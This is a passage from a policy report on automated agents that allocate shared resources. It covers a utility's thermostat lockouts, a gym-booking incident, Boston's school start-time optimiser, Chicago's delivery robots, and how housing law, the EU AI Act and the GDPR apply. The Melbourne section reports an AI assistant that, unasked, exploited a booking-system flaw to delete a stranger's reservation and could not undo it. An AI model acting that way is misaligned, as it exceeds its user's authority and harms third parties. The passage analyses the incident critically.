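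Emmett Romine, a vice president at Xcel, replied that customers had chosen the programme for its incentives and agreed to give up some control. He said the discomfort was brief and helped everybody, and that Xcel had not blocked overrides before in the programme's six years. Talarico said he had no idea that Xcel could lock him out, and that to him an emergency meant a danger to life or limb.

Xcel's case is stronger when the lockout is compared with a blackout, which would have stopped the air conditioning completely, even for people who had never joined the programme. O'Connor (2026) explains in *Electricity Demand Response*, a briefing for Colorado's legislature, that a supply shortage can damage equipment and cause prolonged blackouts, and that utilities may cut off one region after another to prevent this. That risk is a good reason to have a lockout, but not to apply it to every home.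 If all 22,000 homes contributed equally, releasing 220 households with a medical need would have lost only 1% of the reduction in demand.

Xcel Energy's terms for the same programme in Minnesota, which the company submitted in a 2019 regulatory case, let customers opt out of "voluntary events" but not "mandatory events". Xcel could call a mandatory event only after an outside body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, had declared that the supply could no longer meet customers' expected needs. So the company couldn't lock thermostats just because power was expensive. But the terms set no maximum indoor temperature and made no exception for illness. The Colorado terms may have differed.

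They also attached consequences to the ordinary override. Xcel would review how often customers opted out, and could change the terms for those who did so frequently or remove them from the programme. In South Dakota, Xcel had to explain why it should pay customers who could opt out, and answered that it would track opt-outs for abuse. That is fair, since the company is paying for a reduction in demand. But if heat makes a customer ill, her frequent overrides may mean the protection is working. Removal would at least give her back full control of her thermostat, though she would lose $25 a year.

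Xcel owned each free thermostat for two years and could charge customers for it if they withdrew. Account holders also promised to make reasonable attempts to restrict other people's access to the thermostat. The clause is mainly about tampering, but a lodger or visiting parent could lose access under a contract they had never seen.

Denver7 mentions no compensation for the lockout beyond the programme's usual credits. It's unclear whether Xcel has since changed the rule in Colorado. O'Connor lists AC Rewards among the state's current programmes. She notes that Xcel issued an alert urging customers to use less electricity in August 2025, when high temperatures again coincided with a power plant outage, but doesn't say whether it also locked any thermostats. An enrolment page on GreaterGrid offers AC Rewards customers the right to opt out of "any event, any time", but doesn't name a state.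 After the lockout, Boston 25 News (2022) reported that customers generally had a similar right, except in rare system emergencies.

### A place in a Melbourne gym class

In the Melbourne case, the shared resource was a place in a popular gym class. A man identified as Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products, was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can carry out tasks online, using Anthropic's Claude as the model. According to NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System*, the assistant first booked him into a class months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class that week, and he asked whether he could move to the top.

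The assistant removed the first person on the list and described this as a test. Andrew hadn't asked it to do this. The other members had presumably joined expecting everyone to wait their turn, and none had agreed to let someone else's software reorder the list.

The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* reports that Andrew moved from fourth to third in the queue. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* reports that he moved to first, but removing one person could only have moved him up by one. The assistant couldn't reverse the change when he asked, so the stranger would have to rejoin at the back.

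With four people waiting, the assistant moved its principal, Andrew, up one place and the stranger down at least three. The second and third people also moved up, though they had not asked for anything. An assistant that tracked only Andrew's position would record this as a small success.

The booking system didn't check permissions for cancellations. IBTimes UK also reports that it didn't enforce the limits it displayed to members on the website. Those limits would have seemed firm to people using the website, but for an agent they were closer to the written ban on collusion in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' simulated market, which had little effect without enforcement. Andrew had final authority in principle, but he learned of the removal only after it happened.

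Andrew then had the assistant report the flaw to the software supplier, which fixed it, according to IBTimes UK. The fix helps future members, but the stranger remains unidentified, and nothing in the published account suggests that anyone told them why they lost their place. The account comes from Andrew's blog, which OODA Loop's *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot* quotes. The booking company told the Australian broadcaster ABC that it doesn't discuss specific security matters, so the story rests largely on Andrew's word and on what the assistant told him.

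The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the government's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, responded the day after ABC's report. It treated the incident as specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with the user's intent. It advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access, and review and approve their actions, especially those that may involve other users.

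Requiring approval would probably have worked here, because Andrew was alarmed by what the assistant had done. But it leaves the decision to the person who gains from it, and a less scrupulous user could have approved the removal. The ASD advises organisations to scan their software for weaknesses and authenticate the people who use it, which gives the stranger more protection. If the system lets members cancel only their own bookings, an agent can't cancel anyone else's, even with its user's approval.

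The advice to keep to low-risk tasks also may not protect people other than the user. Booking a gym class looks low-risk because the worst outcome for Andrew was missing a class, but the risk fell on someone else, whom he had no reason to think about when he made the request.

### School start times in Boston

School districts often save money by using one bus for several schools. A bus can deliver pupils to one school by 7:30, another by 8:30 and a third by 9:30. If all three started at 8:30, the district would need three buses. A convenient time for one school can therefore force another to start early or finish late.

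Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin describe the software they developed for Boston at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes* (2019). One part plans the bus routes. Another searches for start times, weighing estimated transport costs against other goals, such as letting teenagers sleep later. They report that the routing software saved $5 million a year and let the district run 50 fewer buses. The new timetable would have cut the share of high school students starting before 8 a.m. from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4 p.m. from 33% to 15%.

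In December 2017, the Boston School Committee, whose members the mayor appoints, unanimously approved the reform. The district then announced the new times. Many parents' young children would start much earlier than before, some at 7:15. They would also finish earlier, and parents objected that they would have to change their working hours or pay for afternoon care. After parents protested, the superintendent withdrew the timetable before the end of the month.

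The averages and the objections are compatible because the percentages show how many children would have had a start time that suits their age, but not how hard the change would be for a particular family. Someone who has arranged her shifts around a 9:30 start may be worse off with a time that the optimiser scores as better. The optimiser could account for this difficulty only if the district had first measured it, and the change might be much harder for a parent on fixed shifts than for one who can work from home.

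Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, had put his name to an article criticising how officials used the algorithm. After talking to its designers, he argued in *What the Boston School Bus Schedule Can Teach Us About AI* (2018) that the old school start times had favoured whiter and wealthier families and that the new plan would have been fairer. If so, the protests protected some families from a sudden loss but preserved other families' long-standing disadvantage. Teenagers who would have gained an hour or more of sleep still had to start school early.

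This is the only one of the four cases in which people stopped the decision before it affected anyone. They could do so because officials had to announce the times months before the buses ran. If the software had changed the timetable on its own from one week to the next, parents would have had to adjust to the new times while objecting to them.

### Delivery robots on Chicago's pavements

Pedestrians share pavements without booking space, and usually settle who goes first with a glance or a step aside. In July 2022, Chicago's mayor proposed a trial of small robots that would carry food along pavements and over crossings (Chicago Mayor's Press Office, *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Introduced to City Council*, 2022). The City Council approved it that year.

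Two companies, Coco and Serve, operate delivery robots in Chicago. CBS News' *Chicago Ald. Daniel La Spata seeks feedback about rolling delivery robots* reports that Coco received its licence in November 2024 and that Serve began in September 2025. Serve initially covered 14 neighbourhoods, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). By March 2026, the two companies had about 100 robots in the city, according to Hoodline's *1st ward alderman slams brakes on sidewalk robots after neighborhood revolt* (2026). Serve's robots fit the definition of an agent better than Coco's. The Chicago Sun-Times reports that Serve's robots largely drive themselves, with people stepping in when necessary, while a human always monitors Coco's remotely.

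The Council, the companies and the restaurants had all agreed to the trial, though even the restaurants had limited control. Staff at one told CBS News that the delivery services decide whether a driver or a robot collects an order. Pedestrians had not agreed to take part, but they were also subjects of the test. The city's transport department said it was assessing whether robots could replace vehicle trips "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users".

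Josh Robertson, who started a petition to pause the trial, described a robot coming towards him with bright headlights and said people instinctively get out of the way. Robots have also broken bus shelter glass twice. After one crash, Coco called it a rare event and accepted the full cost of repair, according to Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents*. In early September 2026, a runner filmed several Coco robots blocking a pavement, ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026) reports. CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026) describes residents' frustration with such traffic jams. One company's robots caused that blockage, so it isn't evidence that rival fleets get in each other's way. But with two fleets, limiting each company's robots would protect a narrow pavement only if the city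 also limited the total.

A stationary robot delays a person who can step into the road by a few seconds, but someone using a wheelchair may have no way round it, and a blind person may not know it is there. Hoodline reports that disability advocates raised concerns about safety and accessibility, but gives little detail. The petition, as quoted by Robotics & Automation News, asked the city to pause the trial until it had published its findings on safety and on the Americans with Disabilities Act, held a public hearing and set clear rules.

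Futurism's *Large Area of Chicago Bans Delivery Robots After Resident Outcry* quotes a director at Serve, one of the operators, defending the robots as "an option for the consumer" and "not a mandate". That is true for customers, but pedestrians can't opt out of encountering the robots. Fortune (2026) reports that Coco, another operator, now shares what its robots detect, such as construction zones and fallen scooters, with BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people. These warnings could make some journeys safer, but they don't remove the obstacles, which may include other robots.

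Some residents like the robots. Carlotta Trevino told CBS News that they stop for people and move aside, though she worried about the jobs they replace (*Chicago delivery robot pilot program expansion opposed by majority of Lakeview East*). A man whose security camera recorded one of the shelter crashes told Government Technology that the robots didn't really bother him but had "some issues to work out".

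Both companies wanted to expand across the 1st Ward, and its alderman, Daniel La Spata, asked residents for their views. Of more than 750 people who replied, nearly 84% strongly disagreed with sharing the pavements with robots. People chose whether to answer, so the figure probably overstates opposition among all residents. La Spata refused to allow any expansion. Contrary to Futurism's headline, he let Coco continue where it already operated in the ward, so his decision did not help people living there.

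The trial will end in May 2027 unless the Council acts. This default favors pedestrians, because the companies need a new decision to stay. But it does not help a pedestrian whose way is blocked during the trial, and the Council could renew the trial without settling the petition's demands.

### Who agreed, who had an agent and who could undo the harm

| Case | Who had agreed | Whom the software served | Who could stop it | What followed |
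|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Account holders, some of whom didn't expect a lockout | The utility and the grid | Xcel | No reported compensation beyond the usual credits |
| Melbourne | Andrew, but only to a request for a better place | Andrew | The booking company, through a permission check | A report of the flaw, but no restored place |
| Boston | The School Committee | The school district | Officials | Withdrawal before the timetable took effect |
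| Chicago | The city, companies and restaurants | The delivery companies and their customers | The companies' staff, the alderman and the Council | No expansion in one ward, and payment for a broken shelter |

Consent was clearest in Colorado, where people had signed up and taken payment. Even there, Xcel and its customers disagreed about what the customers had consented to, and only one account holder per home had given consent. In the other cases, somebody agreed on other people's behalf or without thinking of them. The Boston and Chicago authorities could claim a public mandate, but Andrew had no authority over the stranger's place to pass on to his assistant.

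Only Andrew had an agent of his own, and he wasn't the one harmed. An agent acting for the stranger might have noticed the cancellation and complained at once, but it might equally have used the same gap to remove Andrew. For a blind pedestrian in Chicago, the closest thing to a personal agent is a navigation app, which can only help its user avoid a robot and has no authority to make the robot move.

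Nobody could undo the hot afternoon in Denver or return the time a pedestrian spent stuck behind a robot. Coco could pay for the bus shelter's glass because the shelter had an owner who could send a repair bill. The reports describe no comparable payment for discomfort or a lost place in a queue. Complaints in these cases came too late to help, while Boston's parents succeeded because they had notice and a person with authority had to answer them.

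It also helped that thousands of parents in Boston and residents in Chicago knew what was happening, so they could organise. The gym member was alone and may still think the booking system made a mistake. Public pressure also favours people with the time and confidence to apply it, who may not be the worst affected. To learn whom the robots obstruct most, a city would have to seek out wheelchair users and blind residents rather than rely on whoever answers an online survey.

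## What the law lets people enforce

Parents in Boston stopped a school timetable because officials had to answer to them. A tenant in an overheated flat usually has to rely on the law instead. Some laws regulate a result, such as the temperature of a bedroom, regardless of who or what controls it. Others regulate the software or its use of personal data. Housing law often gives the tenant a stronger claim than these do, even though it seldom mentions software.

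### Temperatures a landlord must provide

New York City requires landlords to heat rented homes from October to May, and the city's Department of Housing Preservation and Development (HPD) enforces the rule. According to HPD's *Heat and Hot Water*, homes must be at least 68°F (20°C) between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. whenever it is below 55°F (13°C) outside. At night they must be at least 62°F (17°C), whatever the weather. As written, the rule is a hard limit, because HPD lists no exception for an owner who earns money by reducing demand, or whose tenants' agent agreed to a cooler flat.

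In practice, the heating rule works more like a penalty. A tenant can complain anonymously, and HPD tries to contact the owner and inspect. It issues a violation only if an inspector finds the temperature too low, so an agent that turned the heating down for two hours could restore it before anyone arrived. HPD can ask a court for penalties of $250 to $500 a day for a first violation and up to $1,000 a day for later ones. If the owner still doesn't restore the heat, HPD may hire contractors to do so and bill the owner. This helps a cold tenant more than a fine does, but a contractor can repair a boiler more easily than change how an agent bargains.

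The New York City Comptroller's *Turn Up the Heat* compared nearly one million calls about a lack of heat with 21,610 violations, or about one for every 46 calls. If one breach in 46 led to a $500 fine, each breach would cost an owner about $11 on average, and an operator's agent might earn more than that by cutting the heating. The true cost is probably higher, since several neighbours may report the same cold building and some owners restore the heat before an inspection. But in 1,077 buildings, tenants complained more than five times in every heating season between 2017 and 2021, so complaining hadn't solved the problem there.

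Few if any US states have cooling requirements to match their heating rules, but some cities and counties do, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Local Cooling Requirements to Protect Individuals* (2025). The wording of these rules matters when software runs the cooling system. The City of Phoenix's *Sec. 39-5* requires rental homes that have cooling installed to have a system "capable of" cooling the rooms to 82°F (28°C) if it uses air conditioning, or 86°F (30°C) if it cools by evaporation.

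Suppose an operator's agent lets an air-conditioned flat reach 88°F (31°C) in July to earn a payment, although the chillers could have kept it at 78°F (26°C).

| Place | Landlord's duty | Does the hot flat break the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, Arizona | Provide air conditioning capable of 82°F | Probably not |
| Montgomery County, Maryland, if the tenant controls the cooling | Provide air conditioning that can maintain 80°F | Probably not |
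| Montgomery County, if the landlord controls the cooling | Keep the home at or below 80°F from June to September | Yes |
| Palm Springs, California | Keep the home at or below 80°F at all times | Yes |

Montgomery County's rule depends on who controls the cooling, which is hard to decide when several agents manage it. The tenant may have a thermostat, her agent may have accepted a warmer room, and the operator's agent may set the temperature of the chilled water for everyone. A court could reasonably find that the landlord controls the cooling, because no thermostat setting can cool a flat if the water is too warm. Tempe, Arizona, requires landlords to put cooling equipment under the tenant's control. That comes close to a legal right to override, but it would give tenants little protection if a thermostat counted as control even when software limited its effect.

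A tenant may also be able to claim money if her landlord deliberately leaves air conditioning unrepaired. According to Arizona Courts' *Air Conditioning A/C Issues*, she may recover the cost of other housing, up to a month's rent, or end the lease and claim two months' rent or her actual losses. This remedy suits a broken machine, but if the chillers worked and the software served the shop first, she would have to persuade a court that the landlord had deliberately withheld the cooling.

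### What the EU AI Act counts as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its duties on the providers and users of "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is used in a listed area, such as education or infrastructure, or because it is a safety component of certain regulated products. The infrastructure category covers safety components used in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity, but does not list cooling.

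As of October 2026, these duties do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the change took effect on 27 July 2026.

The European Commission's draft guidelines interpret the infrastructure category narrowly. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. The organisation using it must also have official status as a "critical entity", so the same software in an ordinary office block wouldn't qualify. European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples:

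| System | High-risk? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Yes | It directly affects road safety |
| Traffic analysis that doesn't trigger changes to the signals | No | It only provides information |
| AI pressure sensor for drinking water | Yes | It is a safety component in the water supply |
| Forecast of electricity demand | No | Other systems handle safety |

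One of the Commission's high-risk examples is a traffic system that can give some road users priority over others. The Commission includes it because a malfunction could cause accidents or delay ambulances, not because the system decides who has to wait. That reason would not apply to an agent that divided cooling unfairly but put no one in physical danger.

Ordinary comfort control will usually fall outside the category, because the Omnibus excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, automation or performance optimisation. However, a system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. A resident could argue that software able to overheat her flat meets this test, but the software would also have to be part of critical infrastructure or of certain regulated products. The electricity network's agent is more likely to qualify, especially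 if it prevents overloads rather than just buying cheap reductions in demand.

Ghoroghi's verifier might fit the definition of a safety component better than the agents it checks, because its purpose is to prevent harm. If it also met the other conditions, it would face stricter legal requirements than those agents.

The Act treats software that assigns pupils to schools very differently from a personal assistant that books gym classes, because only the school software falls within one of the listed areas.

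Many older designs will be exempt from the new duties. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A building owner could therefore install software in 2029 that never had to comply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

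### Oversight for the operator, few rights for the resident

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if there is reason to think it poses a risk. These articles give the power to stop the system to the organisation's staff rather than to residents.

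Article 27 of the AI Act requires some organisations, including public bodies and private providers of public services, to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 86 AI Act Right to explanation of individual decision-making*. Both articles exempt systems in the infrastructure category.

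The resident therefore has no right to an explanation under Article 86 in either of the likely cases. The article doesn't apply to the comfort software if that software isn't high-risk, and it exempts the network's agent if that agent is high-risk because it protects the electricity supply. In other areas, AlgoSoc warns that operators may argue that their own systems qualify for an exception to high-risk status, which would also remove the duty to explain.

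### When many small decisions add up

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies whether or not a system is classed as high-risk. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them, or if the person has given explicit consent. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

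The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision with a significant effect. Warming a flat by one degree for two hours seems trivial by comparison, but 40 such events in a summer would add up to 80 hours. A court would have to decide whether "the decision" is each event, which may not have a significant effect, or the standing rule that allowed all 40, which might. Article 22 doesn't explain how to group decisions. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. This broad reading may help the resident, although a credit score describes one identified person and a chilled-water setting doesn't.

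Article 22 may not apply if the operator's agent changes the water temperature for the whole building based on total demand, because the agent may not be making a decision about her or using her personal data. Article 22 would also not apply if a manager genuinely reviewed each plan, because the decision would no longer be solely automated. The effect on her visiting father might be serious enough to qualify, but the system may have no data about him.

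Article 15 of the GDPR may be more useful because it lets people request their personal data, which could include temperatures and settings linked to their flat. These records could support a claim under housing law even if no single decision met the threshold in Article 22. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with rules that allow more automated decisions but still require safeguards, such as a way to obtain human intervention.

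### Overrides in Great Britain

Great Britain's Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 require new home chargers to come with a default schedule that avoids peak hours, and give owners an explicit right to change or override it. Chargers also start after a random delay, normally of up to ten minutes, so that they don't all start together. This reduces the risk of the synchronised peaks that Hein and colleagues simulated. A driver who needs the car urgently can cancel the delay.

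For other appliances, the Energy Act 2023 lets ministers set requirements for devices that adjust their electricity use in response to a remote signal. It also provides for licensing the firms that send these signals. The Act doesn't give every household a general right to override the signals, so such a right would have to come from regulations, the firm's licence conditions or the customer's contract. Licence conditions continue to bind the firm after it has sold the device, so they could cover misleading offers, ignored complaints and unfair treatment of people who often opt out.

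These rules suit a home with its own charger or heat pump better than a flat cooled by a shared plant. The tenant may have no appliance to override, and the operator may not count as a firm that controls household load. In England, she would more likely have a claim against her landlord. Councils treat excess heat as a housing hazard, and a tenant can sue if the heat makes her home unfit to live in. However, the law doesn't set a fixed maximum temperature for every rented home.

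### Three compliant agents and an overheated flat

Suppose the network's agent asks the building to reduce demand, the tenants' agent uses its delegated authority to accept 27°C, and the operator's agent carries out a plan that passed every check. Each agent follows its rules, but the temperature forecast is wrong for the west-facing flats, which reach 31°C, and the visiting father falls ill.

The landlord is the easiest party to hold responsible if the law sets a maximum temperature. An inspector can establish the breach with only a thermometer, without working out which agent caused it. If the landlord only has to provide capable equipment, the tenant may still have a claim under her lease. Her father has no lease, so he would probably have to prove negligence, meaning that someone owed him a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby made him ill.

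Each company could blame another, since the network only made a request, the operator had the tenants' consent, and the provider of the tenants' agent relied on the forecast. But an agent's compliance with its instructions doesn't prove that the company behind it took reasonable care. A court could ask whether a careful operator would have checked the forecast against measurements from west-facing flats. If it finds several companies at fault for the same injury, many legal systems let the injured person recover the full amount from any one of them. That company can then seek contributions from the others. Full recovery protects the injured person if one company is bankrupt, but he must first show that somebody was at fault.

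The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, may make the father's claim easier to prove. He wouldn't have to prove negligence, but he would need to show that a product was defective and caused his injury. When deciding whether it was defective, a court must consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with it, including connected ones. The directive covers injury and damage to property but not discomfort alone, so the father might have a claim, but his daughter, who was uncomfortably hot but not injured, does not.

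Perhaps no one has to give the visitor a full explanation unless he sues. Article 86 probably wouldn't help him, and a data request would give him only information about himself. Ghoroghi's log would contain the whole exchange, but only the parties bound by the rules can see it, and a visitor isn't one of them. If he sued, a judge could order the companies to disclose their records.

Stopping the event is even harder. The network can withdraw its request, the operator can switch off its agent, and the resident can use an override if she has one. A housing inspector or a court has authority over the landlord but probably wouldn't act until the afternoon was over. The AI Act lets authorities restrict or withdraw dangerous systems, but only after an investigation. An outsider therefore has little legal chance of stopping a two-hour event, even if the law provides a remedy later.

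Ghoroghi argues that current rules, including the AI Act, certify systems and providers one at a time, and that none expressly provides assurance when many compliant agents interact. He is concerned about harm that occurs through other parties' reactions, and one of the Commission's examples supports him. The Commission accepts that a faulty forecast from a system that predicts grid imbalances could mislead market participants and affect the grid's stability. It still doesn't consider the system high-risk, because it sees no direct link between the system and the potential harm.

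However, the Act's definition of foreseeable misuse includes interaction with other AI systems, and high-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interacting with other systems. Each provider has these duties for its own product, but nobody has to test the particular combination of agents in this building. The provider of the tenants' agent may not know which operator's agent it will interact with.

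Ghoroghi's claim is convincing about certification but would be too broad if applied to the law as a whole. A maximum temperature applies to the room, so it covers any combination of agents that overheats it. Courts can also consider the conduct of several companies together when deciding liability. But the law doesn't require anyone to test the combination before someone gets hurt. Ghoroghi compares this with financial regulators' move from checking whether individual firms were solvent to protecting the stability of the whole system. For a building, the law could make the operator responsible for testing all the agents together before they control occupied homes.

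### Can human oversight work?

Articles 14 and 22 both rely on people to correct automated decisions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 such policies and argues that they have two basic flaws. First, people generally can't do what the policies expect of them, since they may defer to bad advice or override good advice. Second, requiring their involvement can make a faulty system seem acceptable and shift the blame from the officials and companies that chose it to the person who was supposed to catch its mistakes.

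The building's manager would be in a similar position, with 60 seconds to judge a temperature forecast for dozens of rooms. If she approved the plan that made the father ill, the operator could say that a trained human had authorised it. If she refused every doubtful plan, her employer would lose payments and might replace her.

Green's evidence concerns government decisions, such as those based on predictions about individual people. Overseeing a building is easier in one respect, because a thermometer shows within hours whether the forecast was right, whereas an official may never learn whether a different decision about someone would have been better. But the building's agents act faster, and if the flat has already overheated when the feedback arrives, it can only improve later decisions.

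Supporters of human oversight can reply that Green's criticism applies to badly designed oversight. Article 14 requires the system to help its overseers interpret its output and stay alert to their tendency to trust it too much. An operator can test whether this works by mixing 20 unsafe plans into a simulated week of ordinary ones and counting how many the manager refuses. If she refuses 12, the other eight would have reached the equipment, and the operator would need a better display, more time for review or an automatic limit. The operator should also compare her results with those of the verifier working alone, in case her involvement makes the decisions worse.

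Green wants evidence that oversight works before an agency relies on it, so he could accept such tests. But he also wants agencies to justify using the algorithm at all and to submit that justification to public review. Even a drill in which the manager catches most dangerous plans can't show that tenants should have to accept warmer flats so that the operator can earn a payment. A private landlord may have no legal duty to ask them.
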